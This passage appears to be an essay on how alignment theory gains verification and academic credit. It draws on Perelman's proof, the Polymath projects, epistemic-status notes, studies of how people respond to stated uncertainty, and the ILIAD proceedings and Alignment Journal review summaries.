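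Several teams spent years checking Perelman's work. In *Notes on Perelman's papers*, Kleiner and Lott describe the proofs as "concise and, at times, sketchy". They found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, all of which could be repaired with Perelman's own methods. They posted their first notes in June 2003 and kept extending them in public, and a journal published the refereed version in 2008. In their book *Ricci Flow and the Poincare Conjecture*, John Morgan and Gang Tian recall going through the second preprint with Kleiner and Lott at a 2004 Princeton workshop supported by the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to *Perelman, Poincare, and the Ricci Flow* (2008), the first account to appear in a journal, by Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, ran to 366 pages, more than five times the length of Perelman's papers.

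Perelman therefore avoided submitting his proof to referees, but he did not avoid review. Other people wrote the long version, and referees read that.

The International Mathematical Union (2006) awarded Perelman a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, while experts were still checking his proof, explaining that they had encountered no serious problems in more than three years. He refused the medal. The Clay Mathematics Institute (2010) then awarded him the Millennium Prize on the recommendation of two committees of mathematicians. The prize rules normally required refereed publication but allowed the institute's advisers to accept another form. He refused the prize money too because, according to R&D World (2010), he considered his contribution no greater than Hamilton's.

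The people who filled the gaps in Perelman's proof disagreed about who had filled them. *Structures of Three-Manifolds*, from 2006, credits Cao and Zhu with the first complete and detailed account and calls Kleiner and Lott's notes sketchy at several important points. Cao and Zhu titled their paper *Hamilton-Perelman's Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture and the Geometrization Conjecture*. Jaffe and Quinn's rule might have given the verifiers a large share of the honours, but the medal and the prize went to Perelman alone, which is closer to Atiyah's view of credit. The verifiers still gained substantial publications, which suggests that filling in someone else's details can be worthwhile if the theorem is famous enough.

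Few authors could follow Perelman's route. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (September 2018) assumes that any plausible solution to one of its problems will be "effectively unmissable", but an ordinary preprint may go unnoticed. Perelman was also already prominent in one of the areas of geometry that his proof used.

Claiming to have solved a famous problem guarantees attention but not credit. In 2010, Vinay Deolalikar claimed to have proved that P does not equal NP, which would settle the central open problem of theoretical computer science. Mathematicians examined the argument together online and reached a strong consensus that its errors were probably beyond repair.

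A journal's approval can persuade experts to look at a proof by someone without Perelman's reputation. In 2013, the mathematician Terence Tao heard a rumour that Yitang Zhang had proved a theorem about gaps between prime numbers. Tao was sceptical, as Zhang had published little in the area for over a decade. He began to take the rumour seriously when a friend told him how the argument worked and that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, had already refereed and accepted the paper.

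### Polymath and its pseudonym

In 2009 Timothy Gowers, whose idea about coincidences ARC later developed, invited mathematicians to solve a research problem together in the comments on his blog. Within six weeks they had a convincing outline of a new proof of a known theorem, the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Writing it up took closer to six months. They signed the paper with a shared name, "D.H.J. Polymath", and the *Annals of Mathematics*, a refereed journal, published it in 2012.

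*The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) collects participants' memories of the eighth Polymath project, which set out to improve Zhang's theorem that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70,000,000 apart. Zhang's proof uses patterns of numbers such as \(n\), \(n+2\), \(n+6\). The pattern \(n\), \(n+2\), \(n+4\) is unusable because one of its three numbers is always divisible by 3. Zhang showed that any usable pattern of 3,500,000 numbers contains at least two primes for infinitely many values of \(n\), so the gap between those primes is at most the width of the pattern.

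Participants could lower the limit by finding a narrower pattern or by proving that a pattern with fewer numbers was enough. Separate groups worked on each part, and Tao compared the arrangement to a production line. In about three months they reduced the pattern to 632 numbers and the limit to 4,680. James Maynard, who was not taking part, then found a simpler method that lowered the limit to 600. He joined a second phase, which lowered it to 246.

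The papers again carried the pseudonym D.H.J. Polymath, and online acknowledgements named the participants. Pace Nielsen, an untenured assistant professor, joined knowing that the time "was not necessarily going to be reflected in my tenure file". Nielsen was unsure whether a tenure committee would count a named participant as a co-author, and was happy to give Polymath all the credit but also wanted to "take ownership" of part of the work.

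Maynard had no permanent post, and thought hiring committees might give him little credit because they could not easily measure his contribution. He was partly protected because he had published his breakthrough separately, under his own name, and kept other projects going. Wouter Castryck, a postdoc, felt uncomfortable being a "coauthor" of a paper he did not understand in every detail.

Some colleagues told Gergely Harcos, a more senior participant, that a pseudonymous paper did not deserve much effort. Yet the project brought Harcos far more attention than other work had. These are all opinions from 2014, and none of the participants reports what a hiring or tenure committee decided. The journal that accepted the retrospective asked for the authors' real names, although they had agreed to use the pseudonym again.

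Participants also made mistakes in public. Harcos posted several "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false. Maynard thought he had been more willing to post half-finished ideas, some of them useful, because he had not realised how many mathematicians were reading. Emmanuel Kowalski checked the first long paper line by line and found one minor mistake. Despite his check and the many readers, the referees then found a few more.

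### What agent foundations lacks

Perelman and the Polymath participants worked on problems that mathematicians already cared about. Experts had good reasons to spend months checking their arguments, and could eventually agree on whether the arguments were correct. Andrew Sutherland, another participant in the eighth Polymath project, thought it also helped that the project had a single number to improve, parts that people could work on separately, and a capable leader.

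Work in agent foundations usually meets only some of these conditions.

| Work | Was it a known problem? | Could experts settle whether it was right? | Why did experts check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perelman's preprints | Yes, for a century | Yes, after several years | To settle the conjecture and learn the methods |
| Polymath's bounds on prime gaps | Yes | Yes, one improvement at a time | To beat the record, and later to referee the papers |
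| Logical induction | A known puzzle, but the criterion was new | The theorems, yes; whether the criterion is the right one, no | A funder asked for reviews; referees judged a short version without the proofs |
| Infra-Bayesianism on the forum | Partly; economists had studied similar sets of probabilities | The theorems, yes, after a lot of reading | No public record of a full check |

The lack of outside readers is a bigger difficulty than the proofs themselves. Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism have written proofs that a mathematician could check, but few outsiders have had a reason to, because mathematicians don't expect to build a career by repairing a lemma in a theory that most departments have never heard of. The expert who found the faulty lemma in one of MIRI's papers was reading it because Open Philanthropy had commissioned a review.

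It is harder to agree on what would count as success. In a 2025 forum discussion about whether agent foundations is mathematics or science, a critic compared the field to string theory. The critic argued that neither field makes predictions that anyone can test soon, because string theorists study energies that no experiment can reach and agent foundations researchers study idealised superintelligent systems that nobody can observe. An agent foundations theorist replied that this misdescribed most of the work, which aims to explain agency in general and to make testable predictions about present systems, and the critic asked for examples of such predictions.

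Participants offered one candidate, a commenter's earlier prediction that large language models would, without special training, be fairly good at predicting sequences from the "universal distribution", an idealised mixture of all computable patterns. The prediction was apparently right, and the commenter counted this as evidence but called the connection "very loose". In a separate reply to the critic, a defender of agent foundations conceded that it is not yet a cohesive field and that its existing work is not easy to understand.

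Jaffe and Quinn observed that string theorists could not test their claims by experiment but had found a substitute in mathematicians, who tested the claims by trying to prove them. The mathematicians took part because the claims were about knots and shapes they already studied. Agent foundations has no comparable group of outsiders with their own reasons to check its claims.

Thurston expected in 1994 that programs would help people write formally correct proofs, and a forum author can now use one to show that a theorem follows from its definitions. But no program can establish that a definition of an agent is worth studying. Appel and Kosoy addressed this problem for one part of infra-Bayesianism by proving regret bounds that extended a theory already published at COLT, which gave learning theorists a reason to read the result and a standard for judging it.

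## Epistemic-status notes and what mathematicians are willing to post

Jaffe and Quinn wanted mathematicians to label unproved claims with words such as "conjecture". Many forum authors follow a looser custom and start a post with an epistemic-status note, a line or two about how confident they are and why. Supporters believe these notes help authors publish unfinished ideas and help readers judge them. Critics suspect that a note can also lead readers to trust an argument more than they should.

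### From muflax's tags to LessWrong

Epistemic-status notes began as a way of dealing with old texts. In *Epistemic State*, muflax (2011) explains that he did not want to delete his writing just because he had changed his mind, but worried that readers would think he still endorsed it. He therefore marked each page as believed, partly believed or never believed.

The essayist Gwern adopted the idea and made it more precise. Gwern's *About This Website* lists eight terms for how likely an essay's overall ideas are to be right: "certain", "highly likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely", "highly unlikely", "remote" and "impossible". A separate tag records how complete the page is, so a page can be a finished, careful account of an idea Gwern thinks is probably wrong.

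A LessWrong user called quanticle, commenting on a proposal by Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, wrote that the blogger Scott Alexander took the idea of epistemic-status notes from Gwern but wrote his as free text, mostly to warn readers about very speculative posts. Appleton, who recommends the notes to other writers, calls Alexander one of the earliest well-known bloggers to use them. According to quanticle, others then treated free text as "a license to engage in witticism and signalling", and one note on the EA Forum reads, in full, "Divine revelation".

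*Epistemic Effort*, a post that LessWrong users were citing by December 2016, suggests that authors describe what they did to check an idea instead of how confident they feel. Its examples range from musing about the idea to a literature review or a randomised trial, and include five minutes of serious thought with a timer and a conversation with someone the author respects. One commenter objected that five minutes' thought from the economist Robin Hanson is probably worth more than five hours' research by an average undergraduate. The same is true in mathematics, where a specialist may see at a glance that a lemma is false. Another commenter thought that people who had worked slowly might not publish a post because they would be embarrassed to admit how long it took.

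In 2018, a month after announcing the Alignment Forum's beta version, Raymond Arnold (username Raemon) proposed adding an epistemic-status field to the form for new posts. Authors could leave it empty or choose "Exploratory", "My Best Guess" or "Authoritative", and could then add a comment. The user quanticle wanted to limit the comment to 140 characters and make authors choose a category first, and Habryka replied that this was roughly the plan.

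Vladimir Nesov, another user, compared fixed categories to a multiple-choice test in which every answer is slightly wrong. quanticle replied that using the same few labels loses some of the writer's nuance but lets readers compare and filter posts. Said Achmiz added that free-text notes often make sense only to people who share the author's background, which suits a closed community better than a public discussion. Raemon admitted that he had not tried the labels on existing posts.

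### What a note can add to the word "theorem"

When mathematicians call a statement a theorem, they claim to have a proof. When they call it a conjecture, they have no proof but usually expect it to be true. A proof sketch gives the main steps of a proof without the details. Readers can't learn from these labels who has checked the argument, whether the author still stands by it, or whether the definitions describe anything important.

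Alignment theorists have given readers this kind of information. In a 2023 notice about his power-seeking post, for example, Turner stood by the theorems but not by their relevance to alignment. Like muflax with his tags, he was commenting on an old text after changing his mind. The word "theorem" was still accurate, but readers could not have learned of the change from it.

MacAskill's remark that his critique of functional decision theory was "sloppier" than a philosophy paper is closer to an effort note. Philosophers know the standard for such papers, so they can guess that he has not searched the literature or anticipated every reply. Appel and Kosoy's notice about the obsolete notation in their infra-Bayesianism posts, which is unrelated to confidence, saves newcomers from spending days learning symbols that the pair no longer use.

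A single confidence level does not suit posts that combine a proof with a claim about AI. Suppose a theorist proves something about how an idealised agent treats its off switch. The theorist is 95% sure that the proof is correct, but thinks that a correct theorem would have only a 20% chance of describing real trained systems. The chance that the proof is correct and also applies is

\[
0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.19 .
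\]

If a post's proof is probably fine but its application is probably wrong, a single confidence figure would mislead readers, since 19% would make them distrust the proof and 95% would make them trust the application. None of Raemon's three categories would fit the whole post either, since the proof might be "Authoritative" and the application "Exploratory".

*Epistemic status*, a guide for EA Forum users from 2022, recommends separate notes for separate sections in such cases. It also suggests that authors mention their qualifications, possible biases, the real reason they believe the conclusion, the time they spent and the feedback they received. For a proof, the feedback matters most. A mathematician can learn where to look for errors from "A colleague who works on bandits read sections 2 to 4 and found no mistakes, but nobody has read the appendix", but not from "Fairly confident".

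Notes about the real reason for a belief can also keep a group from counting the same evidence twice. The guide describes three people, one of whom believes something only because another does. The third sees two believers and is persuaded, which makes the other two more confident, although the group has only one person's evidence. This can easily happen with a lemma in a long forum sequence if each reader assumes an earlier reader checked it.

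### Whether notes get more ideas published

In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, Zuegel (2018) describes how an epistemic-status note changed what she published. She had written a well-researched essay arguing that totalitarian government might make sense in a very small state such as Singapore, but she could have argued the opposite equally well, so she left it in a folder for years. When a friend asked about it, she realised that she was happy to discuss the idea in conversation because she could explain how unsure she was, and that she could do the same in a note at the top of a blog post.

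Zuegel calls the epistemic-status note "a hack in order to publish half-baked ideas". Her motive differed from muflax's, but both wanted to keep readers from assuming that they believed everything on their sites. Issa Rice, who later turned a forum post on agent foundations into a preprint, argues in *Belief* that people who publish a page imply that they believe it strongly enough to publish it, which discourages them from posting anything unconventional. A note removes most of that implication, but a hostile reader can still criticize the author for thinking the idea worth publishing.

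Another of Raemon's reasons for the proposal came from the blogger Sarah Constantin. She had written a post that sounded more confident than she was, and when some readers complained, she answered that she found it harder to think while choosing words that people would consider modest enough. With a note, an author can write plainly and state their doubts separately. But Gordon Seidoh Worley, who disliked the proposal, had the opposite experience and worked out what to believe by looking for words of the right strength.

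These accounts make it likely that epistemic-status notes help some writers. Zuegel's is the most convincing, because the essay had already gone unpublished for years. But the accounts come mostly from people who adopted the practice and liked it, and none shows how many posts would otherwise have gone unpublished.

A note may also encourage defensive writing, in which authors focus on avoiding criticism and neglect the reader. If most authors apologise at the top, one who doesn't can look arrogant, and soon even confident authors apologise. *Epistemic status* reproduces 13 notes, most of which express a lot of uncertainty, though they were picked as illustrations and may not be typical. The guide recommends more posts whose authors state their beliefs confidently, if they really hold them. In one of the 13 notes, the author had deleted most of the "weasel words" from the text for clarity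 and used the note to warn that this did not mean great confidence. One clear warning thus replaced a hedge in every sentence, which is the arrangement Constantin needed.

Zuegel also says she can get away with polishing a post less if she admits at the top that she has put little effort into it. She considers this a benefit, but it may leave an essay with some clumsy sentences, or a mathematical post with an unchecked proof. Jeremy Gray had feared something similar from Jaffe and Quinn's labels.

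### How readers respond to stated uncertainty

The journalist Ezra Klein raised a different problem on the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that Scott Alexander and others sometimes put a note such as "epistemic status, 60%" above 5,000 words of very aggressive argument. Klein wondered whether this made readers more careful or led them to conclude that such a rational and self-critical author must be right. He thought probabilities "out of thin air" often made claims sound more convincing. He had no data, but researchers have tested how readers react to uncertainty about public statistics.

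In the first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020), 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Each text gave an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group saw only the estimate, another also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"), and a third also read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

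| Average answer | Estimate only | Estimate and range | Estimate and a sentence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The vague sentence clearly reduced trust in the number. The range caused no statistically significant reduction, and it left trust in the writers almost unchanged. Three more experiments brought the total to 4,249 participants. Across all four experiments, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and the range lowered it by 0.15.

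When van der Bles and colleagues changed "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower, people did not see the number as more or less uncertain. They reacted to the admission of uncertainty but hardly at all to its size. People also found the number no more uncertain when the only sign of uncertainty was the word "estimated". A few hedging words scattered through a post may therefore go unnoticed, which is an argument for putting an explicit warning in one place.

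The same team also tested 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment on the BBC News website in October 2019. Some saw a rate of 3.9%, some "an estimated 3.9%", and some the estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as the others did.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range slightly reduced trust in the number and did not affect trust in its source, whereas saying only that there was some uncertainty could reduce both. In a second study of 2,309 people in Britain, ranges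 also made little difference when the figures were forecasts.

Neither team found the effect Klein feared, that admitting uncertainty makes people trust a claim more. This is only weak evidence against him, because the participants read short texts about statistics, while Klein was talking about long arguments and readers who admire people for stating probabilities. The experiments also give a reason for concern, because they found that a source loses less trust by expressing uncertainty in numbers than in vague words. That is fair when a statistician has calculated a range from data, but an author who invents "60%" may get the same benefit without having measured anything.

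A commenter on *Epistemic Effort* recalled that intelligence analysts had taken great care over terms such as "likely", then discovered that they meant very different probabilities by them. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research that found the same variation among readers. A new reader can therefore use Gwern's scale to tell which of two essays Gwern trusts more, but cannot safely convert "likely" into a percentage.

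Outsiders may not understand the label "preprint". Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024), in *Public understanding of preprints*, asked Americans what the word meant in a science story and analysed 1,702 answers. About 28% of students and 10% of the general public mentioned any part of the usual definition, such as the lack of peer review. Some took the word as a recommendation, including one person who thought it meant that the work was "preliminary but generally agreed upon". They also describe earlier research with five samples, in which a brief statement that a study had not been peer reviewed did not change how credible people found it. People became more sceptical only when they also read a longer explanation of peer review.

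"Epistemic status" is a less common term than "preprint", and a chemist on a tenure committee is unlikely to know it. The EA Forum guide advises authors to link the phrase to an explanation. A commenter there suggested the simpler wording "How sure I am of this" instead.

### How mathematicians judge an uncertain proof

Mathematicians disagree about whether proofs are valid, even in simple cases. This weakens a possible objection to epistemic-status notes, that a proof is either valid or not and so an author shouldn't grade their confidence in it. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), 109 research mathematicians read a purported proof in undergraduate calculus and disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected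 it were more confident in their judgement.

Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that some mathematicians are not fully convinced by a proof they have read, and that some become highly confident in a result because of examples or because an authority vouches for it. If so, an author can call a result a theorem and still honestly say they are only 90% sure of it.

Arithmetic can make the figure surprisingly low. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and the author is 99% sure of each. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance that the whole proof is correct is

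\[
0.99^{20} \approx 0.82 .
\]

An author who is 82% confident in a proof should expect nearly one such proof in five to contain a mistake, even when the author can't point to a doubtful step. Some of those mistakes would be easy to repair, but many mathematicians would probably still feel uncomfortable writing "82%" above a theorem.

A note may also change how much an author's reputation counts. *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2009) reports three experiments with students and research mathematicians. In some situations, both groups found an argument more persuasive when it came from an expert mathematician than when it was anonymous. The paper explains the results with a model in which the name matters only if readers are already unsure about the argument's mathematical status. An author who admits doubt about a proof could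 make readers unsure, and they might then give a famous mathematician's sketch the benefit of the doubt but ignore an equally good one by a beginner.

Researchers tend to say that names matter less. For *Credibility of preprints*, Soderberg, Errington and Nosek (2020) surveyed 3,759 researchers from many disciplines about what would help them judge a preprint. They rated independent verification of the author's claims as highly important, and gave less weight to information about the author and to the views of peers. This does not contradict the experiments, because people are not always good at describing what influences them. But it suggests that a mathematician would rather read "an independent reader has checked the proof" than a percentage, a high karma score or a list of the author's degrees. A machine-checked proof would be better still, because the author could then use the note for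 doubts about the definitions and their relevance.

### What stops a mathematician from posting

None of these studies measures whether an epistemic-status note makes mathematicians more willing to post. The experiments on public statistics tested readers, and those with mathematicians examined how they judge arguments, not whether they would publish them. The mathematicians who have described posting unfinished work in public were mostly discussing other topics, such as the Polymath projects or the arrival of strong AI.

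Maynard recalls posting more freely on Polymath because he underestimated how many people were reading, which is the clearest evidence that an audience can inhibit people. An epistemic-status note would not have reduced the number of readers. But Polymath's format may have made participants more willing to post, as Zuegel's notes did for her, because nobody could mistake a comment in a running discussion for a finished paper.

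Albert Schwarz's flags from A to F are more useful than Gwern's scale for an author who wants to publish an incomplete proof, because readers can see from each flag what work remains. A forum author could give the same information in a sentence, such as "I have checked the finite case in full, and I expect the infinite case to need only a standard limiting argument."

Epistemic-status notes do not help when authors are unaware of their mistakes. Turner misinterpreted one of his own results in his first power-seeking post, so an honest note about his confidence might have misled readers further. Noting that nobody else had checked his interpretation would have been more useful. A new alignment journal prints reviewers' caveats with its papers, and these can cover mistakes that the author has missed.

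A mathematician may have several reasons for not posting, and an epistemic-status note addresses some of them much better than others.

| Possible reason for not posting | What a note can do | What would help more directly |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a public mistake | Shows that the author already had doubts | A private draft, or a pseudonym |
| The labour of writing out every step | Tells readers which steps are missing | A venue that welcomes sketches |
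| Harsh comments | May encourage readers to correct errors kindly | Moderation, or comments by invitation |
| Fear that someone else will finish the proof | Very little | Waiting until the proof is complete |
| No credit from a department | Nothing | A refereed version |

Mathematicians now have more reason to fear that someone else will finish their proof, because any reader can give the problem to an AI system. A careful epistemic-status note makes this easier, because a competitor can use its exact description of the missing lemma as a good prompt.

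Credit may matter more than any of this to someone who needs a university job. A committee member who follows the link on a CV sees the note first, and may find doubt expressed in unfamiliar jargon. The experiments suggest that a vague admission of doubt would do the most damage. An author who wants an academic career should probably name the uncertain step, explain what has been checked and leave out the jokes.

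Raemon's field could have been used to measure the effect on authors. The commenter Adam Zerner suggested trying it for a month, but comparing posts from before and after would also reflect anything else that changed that month. A better test would show the field to a random half of authors and count how many in each group published an incomplete proof. However, few mathematicians post alignment theory. Even with 50 authors in each group, if 20% published without the field and 30% with it, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

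## The ILIAD proceedings and the Alignment Journal

The organisers of ILIAD, a yearly conference on the mathematics of AI alignment, have been trying since 2024 to find proper referees for forum-style theory. Most venues keep referees' reports, including any doubts, private and publish only the decision, but since 2025 the organisers have asked a referee of each accepted paper to write a public account of it. They began with conference proceedings and then founded a permanent journal, the Alignment Journal, which opened to all authors on 22 October 2026. Adam Shimi's 2021 proposal for such a journal had led only to two reviews of forum posts.

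### Nine papers in eight months

About 120 people came to the first ILIAD conference, in Berkeley at the end of August 2024. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) explain in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that they followed it with a refereed collection because academic journals were poorly suited to conceptual and long-term work on alignment. Some academics thought alignment researchers were sloppy and ignored earlier literature, while some alignment researchers thought academics were slow and too impressed by credentials. The two organisers saw a lot of truth in both complaints. They also knew that fields such as game theory and cybernetics had benefited from an early conference followed by a journal.

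The first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months, which the organisers called "silly" because they thought it should take two at most. Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, allocated at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers had little experience of running reviews, had other priorities, and found it hard to apply one standard to every paper. They had worried most that too few people would submit, but enough did, and they thought the overall quality was good.

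Random allocation limits how much a hiring committee can infer from acceptance. A specialist in decision theory might have had to judge a paper on the geometry of neural networks, and could have missed both its mistakes and its reliance on earlier work. Established venues have a milder form of this problem. The editors of the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) used to review all their papers at once for a yearly conference, and found they were choosing reviewers by availability. In October 2026 they began taking submissions all year round, so that an expert editor can look for expert reviewers.

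### Paid reviewers and a public summary

The second issue accompanied the 2025 conference, which had the title ODYSSEY. The organisers planned to post submissions publicly during review and to let anyone send in an unsolicited report. They offered about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether it was favourable or not. A paper got 2.5 reviews on average at about $300 each, and one reviewer could earn another $100 for writing a summary for readers. That comes to

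\[
2.5 \times \$300 + \$100 = \$850
\]

per paper.

The summary is the more unusual part of the scheme. The organisers called it a "reviewer abstract" until the autumn of 2026, when it became the "review summary". It appears with the paper, alongside the author's abstract, and is meant to contain what a reader would most want to know before starting. Reviewers were told to cover strengths, weaknesses and earlier work in 150 to 500 words, and to avoid an overall verdict. They were supposed to describe any weakness they saw so that readers could judge it for themselves.

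First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors after the conference. This might mean payment should depend on the whole exchange, not only on the first report. It might also mean people hurry before a conference and relax afterwards, as the organisers acknowledged. They had no unpaid group for comparison, and they had not yet issued the payments when they described these results in 2026.

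Authors could publish an accepted paper elsewhere, before or after its acceptance. They could therefore get a review at ODYSSEY and still submit to a better-known venue that allowed it. *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* (2026), the invitation to the third conference, does not mention proceedings. By then the organisers were preparing the journal.

### Herrmann's summary of Demski's paper

Abram Demski's paper in the ODYSSEY proceedings is about updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Suppose someone is about to flip a fair coin. On tails, they will ask the agent for $100. On heads, they will give the agent $10,000, but only if they predict that it would have paid on tails. Before the flip, a plan to pay is worth

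\[
\tfrac12\times\$10{,}000-\tfrac12\times\$100=\$4{,}950 .
\]

Once the coin has landed tails, an agent that updates on what it sees has nothing to gain by paying. If it foresees this, it would prefer to rewrite its program before the flip so that it will pay. An agent that follows UDT keeps to the plan that looked best beforehand, so it should have no reason to rewrite itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested testing a decision theory by, roughly, whether an agent using it would choose to keep using it.

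Proving that UDT passes is difficult. Early work considered agents that take an action only if they can prove it meets some standard. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the usual strength cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Such an agent therefore has trouble trusting a future version of itself that reasons in the same system. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility instead, which avoids the obstacle, and sketches proofs for several versions of UDT.

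Demski's later paper calls those proofs not entirely satisfying because they need strong assumptions. It tries again with a model that separates an agent's interior, boundary and environment, and lets the agent send messages to itself across time. An agent that can advise its later self has less reason to reprogram that self.

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann, who wrote and signed the review summary, thought that Demski's most significant contribution might be a definition of a "fair" decision problem. A problem is unfair if it penalises a way of deciding for anything other than the resulting decisions, as when a predictor fines everyone who uses UDT, whatever they choose. The earlier literature lacked a clear definition, and Wolfgang Schwarz had complained as a referee that the long paper on functional decision theory relied on the word "fair" without providing one. Herrmann expected an agreed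 definition to help people compare decision theories, because many existing comparisons assume an answer to the question in dispute.

Herrmann then described two theorems. The first is that, in certain fair problems, an agent using UDT never strictly prefers to modify itself if it believes it will follow its own advice. The second gives conditions under which that belief is self-fulfilling.

The summary also contains several warnings:

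- The notation is dense, and the theorems still need strong assumptions.
- Readers who want new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic", because the paper's contribution is to make concepts clearer by formalising them.
- Copies of an agent have to recognise one another as copies and coordinate.
- If one copy sees red and another sees green, the model treats them as different instances of the agent, just as it would treat one agent that might see either colour. This suits UDT better than theories in which agents update, so the model is of limited use for deciding between the two kinds.

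Herrmann's judgement is almost the reverse of the one MIRI received in 2016. Open Philanthropy's reviewers then mainly considered how hard the theorems were to prove, and Nate Soares complained that they had missed the idea. A philosophy department could read Herrmann's summary as strong support for Demski, but a mathematics department might be put off by the word "anticlimactic".

### Caveats by authors and caveats by reviewers

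Demski's abstract warns readers about the strong assumptions in the earlier paper, but not that the new theorems also rest on strong assumptions, as Herrmann warned. Nothing in the abstract is false, but a reader could easily conclude that the new theorems avoid the problem.

Another ODYSSEY paper shows a larger difference. It models how a system with limited capacity should divide that capacity between circuits for single tasks and circuits that help with every task, and its abstract reports that general capabilities appear abruptly at a certain scale. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, pointed out that nothing in the model learns, since it leaves out training, the supply of data and the computation required. Saurous added that the paper does not explain why many general circuits appear at once, and that it remains unclear how far to believe the model.

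Authors know things that a reviewer can't, such as which lemma they wrote while tired and never reread. They can also explain why they chose a restrictive model, as Demski did, and Herrmann praised that openness. But authors gain or lose by how confident they sound, and a reviewer from a neighbouring field can more easily see which assumption outsiders will find odd.

Authors don't have to endorse the published review summary of their paper, but they can ask for changes, and the journal's rules let them withdraw the paper if the reviewers and editors refuse. Readers will therefore never see the harshest summaries, and a reviewer who wants to avoid a quarrel may soften a criticism. The organisers had feared conflict over the ODYSSEY summaries but found very little, which could mean either that the reviewers were fair or that they softened their criticisms.

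The signature matters a good deal for academic credit. Demski can show Herrmann's summary to anyone, but nobody at MIRI could do that with the anonymous, unpublished review that helped MIRI win a larger grant in 2017. The summary is shorter than an outside letter and gives no overall verdict, but a committee can find out who Herrmann is. Reviewers may leave a summary unsigned, and then the committee has to rely on the editors' choice of reviewer.

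### A university paper on ARC's conjecture

The proceedings also include *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025). ARC's conjecture is that a short piece of evidence can explain why a circuit has an extremely unlikely property. ARC stated it for reversible circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson looked for a version about neural networks, which are what alignment researchers ultimately care about.

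A version for networks needs random networks that behave like random functions, so that their outputs for different inputs are almost independent. Whether they do depends on the activation function \(\sigma\), the simple operation that each artificial neuron applies to its input. In a very wide network with suitably scaled random weights, let \(k\) be the correlation between the signals that two inputs produce at one layer. At the next layer it becomes

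\[
k_{\text{next}}=\frac{\mathbb E[\sigma(z_1)\,\sigma(z_2)]}{\mathbb E[\sigma(z)^2]}
= p_0+p_1k+p_2k^2+p_3k^3+\cdots ,
\]

where \(z_1\) and \(z_2\) are standard normal variables with correlation \(k\). The weights \(p_0,p_1,\dots\) are never negative and add up to 1, and \(p_0\) is zero exactly when \(\sigma\) averages to zero over a normal distribution.

If \(p_0\) is positive, even two unrelated signals become correlated at the next layer. If \(p_0\) is zero and \(\sigma\) is not a straight line through the origin, some of the weight falls on \(k^2\), \(k^3\) and higher powers. These are closer to zero than \(k\), so the correlation shrinks at every layer.

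The common activation function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, has a positive average output. If two signals have a correlation of 0.5, it rises to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 over the next three layers, and the signals eventually become almost identical. Subtracting \(1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 0.40\) from ReLU makes its average output zero. The correlation then falls from 0.5 to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and continues towards zero.

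For networks of the second kind, Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new unlikely property, that no input in a given set produces an output whose values are all negative. If the output has \(m\) independent values, each negative half the time, an input produces an all-negative output with probability \(2^{-m}\). If the set contains far more than \(2^m\) inputs, it would be a remarkable coincidence for none of them to do so. If the conjecture holds for these networks, researchers have some reason to hope that surprising behaviour comes with a structure they can find, but if it fails, they should expect to find networks that nobody can explain.

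An anonymous reviewer called the theorem "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one, which helps readers decide how much credit it deserves. A footnote in the paper gives a different kind of caveat, for people who want to use the theorem. For most activation functions, the network's width has to grow exponentially with its depth, and even this assumes that some small terms stay small.

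The two authors work at the University of Texas at Austin, so a university group took up a problem that an alignment nonprofit had posed online. They attribute the conjecture to ARC and cite its forum post. But Scott Aaronson has ties to the field. He had worked on AI safety at OpenAI as a visiting researcher, Open Philanthropy supported the paper through a grant for complexity theory and alignment, and he now advises the Alignment Journal. The case suggests that a precisely stated conjecture can interest a complexity theorist, at least when the work is funded.

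### Who runs the Alignment Journal and what they accept

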